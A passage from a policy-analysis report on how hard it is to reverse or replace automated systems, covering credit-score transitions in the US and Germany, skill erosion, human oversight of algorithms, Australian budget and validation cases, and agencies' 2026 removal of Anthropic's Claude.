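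SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, now calculates its score by adding up points. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, explains that someone with no record of missed payments gets 264 of a possible 999 points for that alone. Someone who has just settled a recorded default gets 100 points instead, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. If the default is still unresolved, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

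A lender may refuse anyone below a certain score, charge them more, or look at other facts as well.

### The American mortgage score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. For decades they required a score from a single model, now called Classic FICO, whenever a borrower had one. The score affects the fee they charge on each loan, and a fee half a percentage point lower saves US$1,500 on a US$300,000 mortgage.

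In 2018 Congress passed the Credit Score Competition Act, which required their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving other models. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, the agency published its rule in August 2019, and the two companies invited applications in February 2020. In October 2022 the FHFA approved FICO 10T, from the company behind the old score, and VantageScore 4.0, from a firm created by the three national credit bureaus. Both models track how a borrower's debts change over time, while Classic FICO uses a single snapshot, and both can consider rent payments. The FHFA says they predict defaults better.

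The plan then changed repeatedly.

| Announced | Plan for the new scores |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Lenders must eventually supply both scores with every loan |
| February 2024 | Both scores due in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| January 2025 | Date to be determined |
| July 2025 | Lenders may choose VantageScore 4.0 or Classic FICO |
| April 2026 | VantageScore 4.0 starts with selected lenders, FICO 10T to follow |
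| September 2026 | VantageScore 4.0 open to all approved lenders |
| November 2026 | FICO 10T to open to all in September 2028 |

The trade publication HousingWire gives an even earlier date, the first quarter of 2024, and says that objections from the industry and members of Congress caused a delay. The FHFA's account suggests that this date was for a related change that would let lenders use reports from two credit bureaus instead of three.

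By late 2026 Classic FICO had a competitor but was still in use. Fannie Mae reported that 37% of the conventional applications lenders entered in its underwriting software in September included a VantageScore (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). Lenders may have priced a smaller share of loans on it, since some request both scores. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both new models from January 2027. FICO 10T's first test loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are due in December 2027, though the dates could still change (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO but has not said when.

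In July 2026, two months before VantageScore 4.0 opened to all lenders, its owner released version 5.0.

### Why nobody moved first

Several groups had to prepare for a new score:

- Lenders had to change their application software and the minimum scores they set.
- Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to update the programs that assess loans and take delivery of them, and their tables of fees.
- Private mortgage insurers, which cover part of the loss if a borrower defaults, needed new prices. The financial requirements that insurers must meet also had to change.
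- Investors use scores to predict which borrowers will default or repay early. To do this with a new score, they needed to know what it would have been on millions of past loans.

A lender could not switch to a new score alone, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not accept a loan without the old one. Insurers had little reason to set prices based on a score that no loans used, and investors needed historical data to value loans that used it.

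Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing for a new score would cost a lender US$2 million. The score would be worth US$5 million to the lender, but only if four other groups were ready on time. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that all four will be ready is above 40%. If the lender thinks each group has an independent 80% chance of being ready, the chance that all four will be is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so it goes ahead. At 75% each, the chance is only 32%, so it waits. The other groups make similar calculations about the lender. Each postponement gives everyone a reason to be less confident about the next date, so one delay can cause more.

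The obstacle to replacing an established credit score differs from the increasing returns that protected QWERTY, because a regulator could set a date for everyone to switch. But the FHFA's original plan made coordination harder than necessary by requiring both new scores on every loan, so a problem with either one would delay the other.

FICO was the main holdout. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published historical VantageScores in July 2024 but could not publish historical FICO 10T scores until July 2026. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) describes the missing data as a major obstacle, which FICO agreed to remove only in December 2025. FICO probably lost little by waiting, because it also sold the old score. It agreed five months after the FHFA decided to let VantageScore go ahead separately, by which time waiting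 had begun to help its rival.

Change was much faster once lenders could choose. The rollout was to begin with 21 approved lenders, according to *Breaking Advocacy Update* in MBA Newslink, from the mortgage bankers' association. Bolivar counts 50 lenders in the pilot, which started on 1 May 2026. All approved lenders could take part by 9 September, although Sinnock (2026), in *Pulte moves give whole loan sellers reason to act on VS4*, warned that some might not be ready.

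Letting lenders choose between two credit scores can also lead Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to charge too little for risk, even if neither scoring model is biased. For example, two borrowers may be equally likely to repay, but one scores 680 on the first model and 720 on the second, while the other scores 720 and 680. Either model used alone would give them an average of 700. A lender that picks the higher score for each loan gets both priced at 720.

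The two companies used to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan, but since October 2026 they have applied the same fee table to VantageScore and FICO scores. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, said the company had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 get a VantageScore of 708. The FHFA says it will add safeguards as appropriate.

### Whose estimates?

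The FHFA's history of the transition does not put a figure on what it cost the industry. Most of the published numbers are about prices or savings, and come from organisations with something to gain:

- VantageScore (2026) claims that its model will save consumers and lenders more than US$1 billion. It sells the model.
- Rocket Mortgage, which is making VantageScore its preferred model for many loans, reports an average saving of US$1,600 at closing. This average covers only the borrowers who saved money.
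- Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, says FICO has raised its price per person by 1,800% since 2020. He is campaigning against what he calls its monopoly.
- FICO, which wants to keep its customers, has promised to hold its wholesale price at US$10 for lenders and brokers in one of its programmes.
- Brokers complain of paying more than US$200 for a set of three credit reports. The credit bureaus' trade association says that using three reports is critical to the industry's safety, but its members sell those reports.

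It is hard to say whether keeping Classic FICO for so long was a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard without an independent estimate of the cost of switching. Their usual remedy, in which the owner of a better product pays people to adopt it, could not work at first. VantageScore's owners were large companies that could have afforded to pay lenders, but a discount could not help a lender that needed a FICO score to sell its loans.

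### A German score on trial

The German case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Swedish benefits agency said something similar about its risk score.

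OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed. EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score itself was such a decision, or only the lender's refusal.

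In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused an applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU also reasoned that counting only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not have to explain it and the bank would not know enough to do so.

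The ruling allows scoring only if the person has consented, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, so it might not apply to a lender that gives the score little weight.

### What changed in Germany

SCHUFA had already begun a transparency campaign in 2022, so the court was not the only reason for the new score. Companies could use it from April 2025, and consumers could see it from 17 March 2026. It uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and replaces six scores for different industries. SCHUFA says that 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If that applied to all 68 million people in its files, more than 5 million would have moved down.

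Some consumers complained about their scores. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes a man with over €300,000 in available funds and no debts who scored only 695. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such results are.

Parliament took longer than SCHUFA. The government approved a draft law in February 2024, but the coalition collapsed that November before parliament passed it. Parliament passed a largely similar rule in April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November, almost three years after the ruling. Under the text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), scores covered by the rule may not use a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data or bank transactions. People can ask which criteria mattered most and have a human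 reconsider a decision based on the score.

The new score may already need changing. Published lists of its 12 criteria differ: Huertas includes the person's age, while IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* includes how long they have lived at their current address. Either criterion would be hard to reconcile with the new law.

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the body of Germany's data protection authorities, says in its decision *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that a company still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data. People also have to show that a score affected them. According to Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice made this easier in October 2026 by accepting that a refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score is sufficient evidence. For one man in that litigation,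 enquiries from the same bank had returned chances of paying that ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation.

Meanwhile, most companies still used the old scores. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* says that about 25% of its scoring customers had switched, including only eight of the largest 100. SCHUFA expected half of all customers to switch by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval first, so SCHUFA will keep the old scores available until the end of 2028, five years after the ruling.

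### The case for going slowly

A credit score is useful partly because people know how often borrowers with each score have defaulted. Suppose 2% of borrowers with an old score of 700 default, but 3% of those with a new score of 700 do. An insurer that kept its old prices for 100,000 such loans would face 1,000 more defaults than it had charged for. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee so many mortgages that a mistake like this could affect much of the market, which is a good reason to test a new score before everyone depends on it.

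The tests are limited, however, because the published historical scores begin in April 2013. The bureaus have no reliable data on changing balances before then. The scores cover the pandemic, but waiting another year or two would not extend them back to the 2008 financial crisis, the period for which a lender would most want to know how the new models would have performed.

Delay also hurts people the old score underrates, such as tenants who always pay their rent. Others benefit from the delay. Ali Ault, a loan originator, said that people like her with long credit records would score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO.

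### How much of the delay was coordination?

Coordination among the many organisations involved explains only part of the American delay. Writing the rule, inviting applications and testing models took more than four of the eight years between the statute and the general opening of VantageScore. During that time, lenders and investors had no approved score to prepare for.

The coordination explanation fits the next two years or so better. The FHFA held forums, surveyed the industry and received nearly a thousand responses, but still missed its target date. But the delay was partly due to its own requirement for two scores at once, and partly to FICO's missing data. After the FHFA dropped that requirement, VantageScore went from permission to general use in fourteen months.

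In Germany, SCHUFA owns both the old and new scores, and each customer can switch separately while the old ones remain available, so customers have much less need to wait for each other. Yet the transition will take more than three and a half years from April 2025. This suggests that testing, supervisory approval and reluctance to change working software are probably enough to make replacing a score slow.

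The harder coordination problem in the United States may come when the FHFA retires Classic FICO. Lenders have been able to adopt VantageScore one at a time because the old score is still accepted. Withdrawing it would force the remaining lenders, and the insurers and investors who deal with them, to be ready by the same date.

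## What happens to staff, budgets and law once a procedure is automated?

German lenders can keep using SCHUFA's old scores until the end of 2028 because SCHUFA is still calculating them. By contrast, an agency that automates a procedure usually stops doing the work by hand. Its staff forget the old method or leave, its budget comes to depend on the savings, and parliament may change the law to match what the agency does. This reliance can build up without anyone deciding that the procedure should be permanent.

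### Forgetting how to do the work

Skill loss is hard to detect while software does the work, because nobody asks people to use the skill. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) describes a case that researchers found by accident when they went to an accounting firm in northern Europe to ask about automation in general. The firm, called AccComp in the paper, had recently switched off a program, and its accountants were struggling to do the program's work themselves.

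The program dealt with fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. Tax rules and accounting rules may spread the cost of a machine over several years in different ways, and if nobody tracks the difference, a mismatch builds up that is hard to trace later. AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008. The new program then did the calculations and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed.

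The program was almost always right, so the accountants stopped checking it. AccComp had taken some precautions against this. The program could display explanations of its calculations, and one accountant attended outside training and passed the lessons on to the rest. But the others rarely looked at the explanations, one recalled tuning out during the training, and managers never tested what anyone knew.

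In 2015 AccComp's managers dropped the program to put the whole firm on one accounting system, without realising how much the program did. The accountant with the outside training left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of rules, because the accountants hadn't known anyone needed to. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's supplier to correct the figures.

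To recover their skills, the accountants studied the old program's manual and worked backwards from its spreadsheets. The firm made training compulsory, held workshops on sample cases and had staff write their own guides. By mid-2017, roughly two years after the program was removed, their skills were clearly improving.

The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, only a few of whom had done much fixed-asset work. They described from memory what they used to know, and nobody had tested them before or after. The length of use is also uncertain, since Rinta-Kahila gives it as seven years, while *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, gives it as more than a decade. The earlier paper cites some studies in which auditors who relied on decision software for a long time ended up knowing less, and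 others in which workers kept their skills or replaced them with skill in using the software.

AccComp was fairly well placed to recover. It still employed accountants who had done the work by hand, it could hire the supplier's experts, and training courses existed because other firms still did the same kind of accounting. A benefits agency that wanted to revive its own way of assessing claims might find that nobody outside the agency had ever known how to do it.

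### Fewer people

Even if an agency dismisses no one, it can lose the staff it would need to decide cases by hand again. Suppose it has 1,000 caseworkers when it automates, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and it trains no new ones. About 590 will remain after five years and 480 after seven, and none of them will have decided a case since the procedure was automated.

Some agencies have shed staff much faster, including the IRS in 2025 and Denmark's tax agency before its debt-collection system failed.

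In New Zealand, the main public-sector union, the Public Service Association, says something similar is happening at the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits. In August 2026 the union's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) blamed job cuts and hurried legislation for a series of mistakes. The union said the ministry had wrongly suspended some people's benefits after a change in the law, and that thousands of pensioners had missed a winter energy payment. The ministry had lost hundreds of staff and was making more decisions automatically, and the union warned that the ministry no longer had enough people to monitor those decisions.

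The union represents public servants and has an interest in protecting their jobs. It says that people, not software, processed the change in the law, so the suspended benefits are evidence about rushed legislation and perhaps understaffing, not about automation. They still matter for reversal, because an agency already behind with its paperwork could not easily take over cases that software had been handling.

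### Does it help to keep a human reviewer?

Many agencies keep an official in the process to check the software's recommendations. This could preserve human judgment and catch errors, but only if officials do not simply accept whatever the software recommends. Psychologists have often found automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong, in aviation and healthcare.

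*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people rely too much on algorithmic advice in government decisions. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a predicted performance score from 1 to 10 and a short written evaluation by a personnel officer. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so the two always conflicted. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had.

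If people are biased towards automation, they should be more likely to drop the lowest-scoring teacher when they think the score came from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | About 5% | About 8% |

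The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants, but they took part only weeks after the Dutch cabinet had resigned over the childcare benefits affair. A third of them named that affair when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could also be due to chance.

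The second experiment did find a different kind of bias. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3% of participants dropped her, compared with 8.6% when her surname was Dutch. This difference appeared whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. It was barely statistically significant, and the civil servants later tended to do the opposite, perhaps also because of the scandal.

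These results are good evidence that officials don't automatically obey an algorithm. But the participants made a single decision, with the opposing evidence next to the score. Visa officials in Croydon had only minutes for each application, and the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims could not see why a score was high. The participants also hadn't spent seven years with a program that was nearly always right, which is what persuaded AccComp's accountants to stop checking. People who are sceptical of a program's recommendations at first may well accept them without reading them after seeing many.

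The experiments also can't show whether people were right to ignore the scores. The researchers had told them the scores were 95% accurate, so those who overruled a score may have made a worse decision.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people are generally bad at telling which algorithmic recommendations to reject. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word.

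Green considers the first approach the weakest, since an agency can satisfy it by having someone sign off on every decision. But discretion doesn't reliably help either. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

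Green also argues that oversight rules make faulty algorithms easier to defend. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, as the Home Office did with its visa tool. If critics accept this answer, the agency could take longer to decide to stop using the algorithm.

Reviewers can also only partly replace an automated procedure, because working out a care budget from a person's file takes more knowledge than checking whether a proposed budget looks reasonable. AccComp's accountants were nominally reviewers and were legally responsible for the reports they sent to the tax office, but they still forgot how to produce them.

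### Savings the budget already counts

Australia's federal budget includes forward estimates, which forecast revenue and spending for the three years after the budget year. When ministers approve a measure that should save money, officials include the expected saving in these forecasts. If a later minister stops the measure, the forecast budget balance worsens by the saving still expected. Stopping the measure therefore appears as a cost, even if it was never going to save that much.

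Suppose officials expect a measure to save 300 million a year for four years, after running costs. In fact it recovers 100 million a year and costs 120 million to run, so it loses 20 million a year. Stopping it after two years would save the government 40 million over the remaining two years. But the budget would look 600 million worse, because the forecasts for those years still include the expected savings. Officials could correct the forecasts first, but then the minister would have to admit the measure had failed.

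Robodebt entered the budget in 2015, and the government expanded it in later budgets, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* describes it as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.5 billion over five years. The expected savings eventually reached A$4.7 billion, and each expansion would have made the budget gap left by stopping the scheme look bigger.

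How much this influenced ministers is harder to establish, since they also had political reasons to continue. According to cabinet documents reported by Bajkowski (2022) in *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live*, senior ministers had serious misgivings about the financial assumptions well before the scheme became policy.

Robodebt cost the government more than it saved, even though the government's forecasts would have made it expensive to abandon. The royal commission's total for the cost, quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, includes the expense of suspending the scheme and winding it back.

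When a budget counts on a saving that the measure was never going to produce, the shortfall isn't a real cost to society, because the money would never have existed. In the window model, it raises the cost of reversal only for the government, much as refunds do. The whole increase comes on the day of the budget, which can be before the software has handled any cases.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it requires a change in the law. Such a statement might have stopped Robodebt at the start, but the requirement wouldn't change how a budget records the end of a measure.

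From July 2028, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development plans to adjust people's benefits automatically, using pay data from the tax authority. Its *Income charging factsheet Budget 2026* (2026) already includes further savings from extending this plan, two years before the automatic charging starts. The design looks safer than Robodebt's because the ministry intends to charge income week by week rather than average it over a year. But if the software is late or faulty, ministers will have to choose between running it anyway and explaining a budget shortfall.

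### Changing the law to fit the practice

When an agency discovers that a procedure is unlawful, the government can ask parliament to change the law instead of the procedure. Australia has recently been doing this by passing laws that treat past decisions as if they had been lawful, which lawyers call validation. The Dutch parliament did something similar in advance when it wrote detailed rules for student grants in 1986.

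One of these laws dealt directly with a software error. From 2018, the federal education department's computer system applied the wrong start dates to childcare subsidies, so it paid some families too much and others too little. Parliament validated the decisions in November 2025, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* (2026), which adds that it is unclear how many people the error affected.

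A much larger case concerned income apportionment, a method Centrelink used for about thirty years to work out how much income to count in each fortnight. The Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment* gives the example of Duncan, a student with a café job whose payslip showed A$700 for two weeks but not the days worked. Twelve of the 14 days fell in one benefit fortnight and two in the next. Centrelink assumed Duncan earned A$50 a day, so it counted A$600 in the first fortnight and A$100 in the second.

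The law at the time required Centrelink to count income in the fortnight when the person earned it. If Duncan had worked only on the last two days, the correct amounts were A$0 and A$700. Centrelink's method resembled Robodebt's averaging, but it spread income over a single pay period rather than a whole year, so the errors were usually much smaller. It was also a long-standing office practice rather than a single program. The case is still relevant because any agency that made millions of routine calculations by a faulty method would have the same trouble undoing them.

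Senators questioned the method in October 2020. That December, an unrelated reform made the method unnecessary for new payments by letting Centrelink count income when an employer paid it. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, stopped raising debts for earlier periods in mid-2021 but did not pause collecting existing ones until October 2023. In July 2025, the Full Federal Court settled how officials should have calculated the debts.

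By then, the method might have affected 5.5 million debts worth A$4.4 billion, owed at some point by about 3 million people, according to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025). People had fully repaid 97% of the debts, and the average debt was 19 years old. Only a manual review could show whether a particular debt was wrong.

### The case for validation

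The government argued that it could not reasonably reopen so many old decisions. Recalculating or waiving the debts would distress the people concerned and occupy thousands of officials for many years, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025).

This is plausible. In 2023 Services Australia tried reviewing a sample of the debts. For the first 562, investigating a debt took an average of 1 hour 9 minutes and recalculating it took 3 hours 41 minutes, according to an internal email on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know. The full sample of 970 suggested that about 63% of the debts had used the method. Investigating all 5.5 million debts and recalculating only that 63% would take about 19 million hours, or around six years' work for 2,000 full-time officials.

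Most people would benefit little from recalculation. In the sample, the median debt changed by less than A$100, which might not cover the official's wages for recalculating it. A third of the debts went up. Refunding everyone in full would have avoided the recalculations, but the small changes suggest that most of these people owed roughly what they had paid.

Parliament passed the validating law in December 2025. It covers calculations of income from July 1991 to December 2020 and, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025), expressly excludes Robodebt's averaging. People can apply for a payment in recognition of the mistake, and those who don't accept one keep certain rights to sue. The package, including more generous rules on waiving debts, should cost A$286.4 million over four years.

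Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, said that compensation would be for debts from 2003 to 2020, which leaves out the first twelve years that the validation covers. Apportionment was generally unlawful while Centrelink was using it, but officials who now assess income from before December 2020 must use it whenever the evidence shows the pay period but not the fortnight in which someone earned the money.

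The Australian Greens objected in their *Additional Comments* to making the method lawful retrospectively. The Office of Impact Analysis, which checks the quality of the government's policy analysis, rated the department's work "adequate" but wanted more detailed cost and benefit figures. Without them, it's difficult to judge whether a cheaper partial remedy was possible, such as recalculating only the largest or most recent debts.

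The argument for validation also gets stronger the longer an agency fails to notice a mistake. If someone had caught this one in 1995, Centrelink would have had only a few years of debts to correct, and most people would still have had their payslips. An agency that expects parliament to validate its mistakes may look for them less carefully. That probably wasn't the problem here, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had genuinely misunderstood the law.

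Child support is a more worrying case because Services Australia knew about the problem. A 2018 amendment accidentally entitled some parents to payments when they cared for the child less than 35% of the time. Services Australia noticed this in February 2019 but kept refusing the payments because it thought people would find the result "unfair and nonsensical". The Department of Social Services told it to follow the law. Officials tried four times to prepare a correction, but none reached parliament. By March 2024 the problem might have affected 16,600 parents, with an average of about A$560 at stake in each case.

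The Ombudsman condemned this in January 2026, and the next month the government introduced a bill to restore the 35% rule and validate the past refusals. For more than six years, Services Australia had applied the law it thought parliament should have passed. It was probably right about what parliament had meant, but the affected parents could not easily challenge decisions they didn't know were unlawful.

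By November 2025, Services Australia had registered 144 possible breaches of the law in its own work, according to the Parliamentary Library. It thought 16 of them needed new legislation, and it was still following the practice in 12 of those cases. It had also found that social security law might not allow it to automate advance payments, which give people part of their benefit early, and the 2026 bill does not address this problem.

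## How hard is it to change the supplier behind a system?

An agency that has lost its caseworkers may be unable to return to human decisions, but it can still try to move the work to another company's software. This should be easier than reversal because nobody has to relearn the old job. Even so, the IRS and the American mortgage industry spent years on it. Their systems were unusually entangled, so records of more ordinary purchases may be a better guide.

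### How often buyers leave

The economist Shane Greenstein's *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (1993) is the study of federal mainframe purchases that Farrell and Klemperer cite. The government kept an inventory of its computers, so Greenstein could compare what each office bought with what it already owned.

An office that buys from IBM twice may be stuck with IBM, or IBM's machines may just suit its work. To separate these explanations, Greenstein used a statistical model in which a supplier's chance of winning depends both on how well its machines suit the buyer and on whether the buyer already has some of them. Existing suppliers had an advantage even after accounting for this fit. Offices also tended to choose machines that were compatible with the ones they had, which suggests that they were protecting their own programs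 as well as a familiar relationship.

An office can change suppliers even when the incumbent has an advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that four suppliers suit an office equally well, so each would normally have a 25% chance of winning. If incumbency doubles a supplier's weight in the choice, its chance rises to 2 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 40%. The office is then twice as likely to stay as to pick any particular rival, but it still has a 60% chance of leaving. The model also can't account for reasons the inventory doesn't record. For example, an office might stay because the supplier's engineers are good.

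Switching seems to be much rarer in cloud computing, where customers rent computers and software over the internet. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished investigating this market in July 2025 and found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It blamed technical differences between providers and the fees they charge for moving data out. At 1% a year, about 90% of customers would still be with the same provider after a decade.

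Some cloud customers who haven't switched are presumably happy with their provider. A customer can also use a second provider for new projects while staying with the first, which would not count as switching. Most cloud customers are also businesses, and nobody was ordering them to leave. It helps to look at governments that decided to drop a supplier and had to carry out the decision.

### Indiana and IBM

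In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract, worth about US$1.3 billion, for IBM to modernise and run much of the application process for food stamps, Medicaid and cash benefits. Until then, a family usually dealt with a caseworker in its county office. Under the new system people applied online or by telephone, sent their documents to a central office for scanning, and spoke to whichever call-centre worker answered.

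The rollout began in pilot counties in October 2007 and eventually covered 59 of the state's 92 counties. Applicants complained of lost documents, long waits and refusals for "failure to cooperate" when they had sent everything they were asked for. Governor Mitch Daniels had championed the contract, but he announced its cancellation in October 2009, and it ended that December.

Indiana could act this quickly partly because it kept the call centres and electronic files and took over IBM's subcontracts, so many of the same people carried on working. It also brought back local caseworkers and increased face-to-face contact. The result, which the state called a hybrid system, was part replacement and part reversal.

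The argument about money took much longer. Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010.

| Year | Court outcome |
|---|---|
| 2012 | A trial judge finds for IBM and awards it about US$52 million |
| 2016 | The Indiana Supreme Court rules that IBM seriously breached the contract, but lets it keep US$49.5 million of the award |
| 2017 | A second trial judge awards the state US$128 million, or about US$78 million after subtracting what it owes IBM |
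| 2019 | The Indiana Supreme Court leaves the state's net award in place |

The US$49.5 million is roughly what Indiana had to pay IBM for the means to carry on without it. About US$40 million was for taking over the subcontracts, and the rest was for equipment the state kept. The total is about 4% of the contract's value. It excludes the cost of setting up the hybrid system and nine years of legal fees on both sides.

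Nobody in Indiana could have known in 2009 that the state would end up better off, and by 2012 it had lost the first trial. After that result, a cautious official who wanted to drop a supplier might reasonably have decided to wait for the contract to expire.

### The order to remove Claude

A large language model should be easier to replace than a welfare contractor, because all such models take instructions in ordinary English. The US government tested this in 2026, though not because any model had performed badly.

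The Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for businesses linked to foreign adversaries.

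Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reports that a notice went out at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) less than an hour after Trump's post, and that thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. An unnamed HHS leader said everybody's work was lost.

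Many HHS staff seem to have lost the use of their work in Claude for about a month, rather than the work itself. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes the department's access as "temporarily disabled", and in an earlier email that FedScoop obtained, HHS promised to preserve users' history. When staff got Claude back, their old conversations and data were still there, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion': Federal workers can access Claude AI again*. Some projects may still have disappeared, and for someone with a deadline in March, losing access for a month may have been about as bad as losing the work.

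Other departments had less trouble. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been using Claude to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google. The Office of Personnel Management was still only experimenting with Claude. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to work with several models, so it could switch to one from OpenAI. But Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new model's training data stopped in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. The department could switch quickly partly because it accepted a worse model, at least for a time.

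These were mostly people using a chatbot or a coding assistant. The HHS leader expected far more work for any agency that had built whole systems on Claude. A contractor that relied on a subcontractor using Claude might also have to find another one, at a cost it had not included in its bid. There seems to be no published total for the cost of the removal.

On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles most federal technology purchasing, then restored Claude to the GSA chat service and list of approved products. Agencies that had obeyed at once could now switch back to Claude, but those that had delayed had avoided switching at all. An unnamed industry source quoted in The Hill's *White House, Pentagon drift apart on Anthropic fight* (2026) said most providers were waiting for clarity while preparing to switch to other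 models if necessary.

### Seven months at the Pentagon

The Pentagon had used Claude on classified networks since 2024, mainly through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to The Hill's *Military commanders given deadline to remove Anthropic products from systems* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September.

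A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different model was simple. But the Pentagon also had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it and get security approval for its replacement. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in the same article, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

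Users had also adapted to Claude, learning over months which requests it handled badly and which answers to check twice. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The accountants at AccComp did not face this kind of skill loss, in which staff still know how to supervise a model but some of what they know applies only to the old one.

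Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes the move away from Claude as insiders saw it in March. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer also planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline.

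Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The actual timetable was shorter:

- On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
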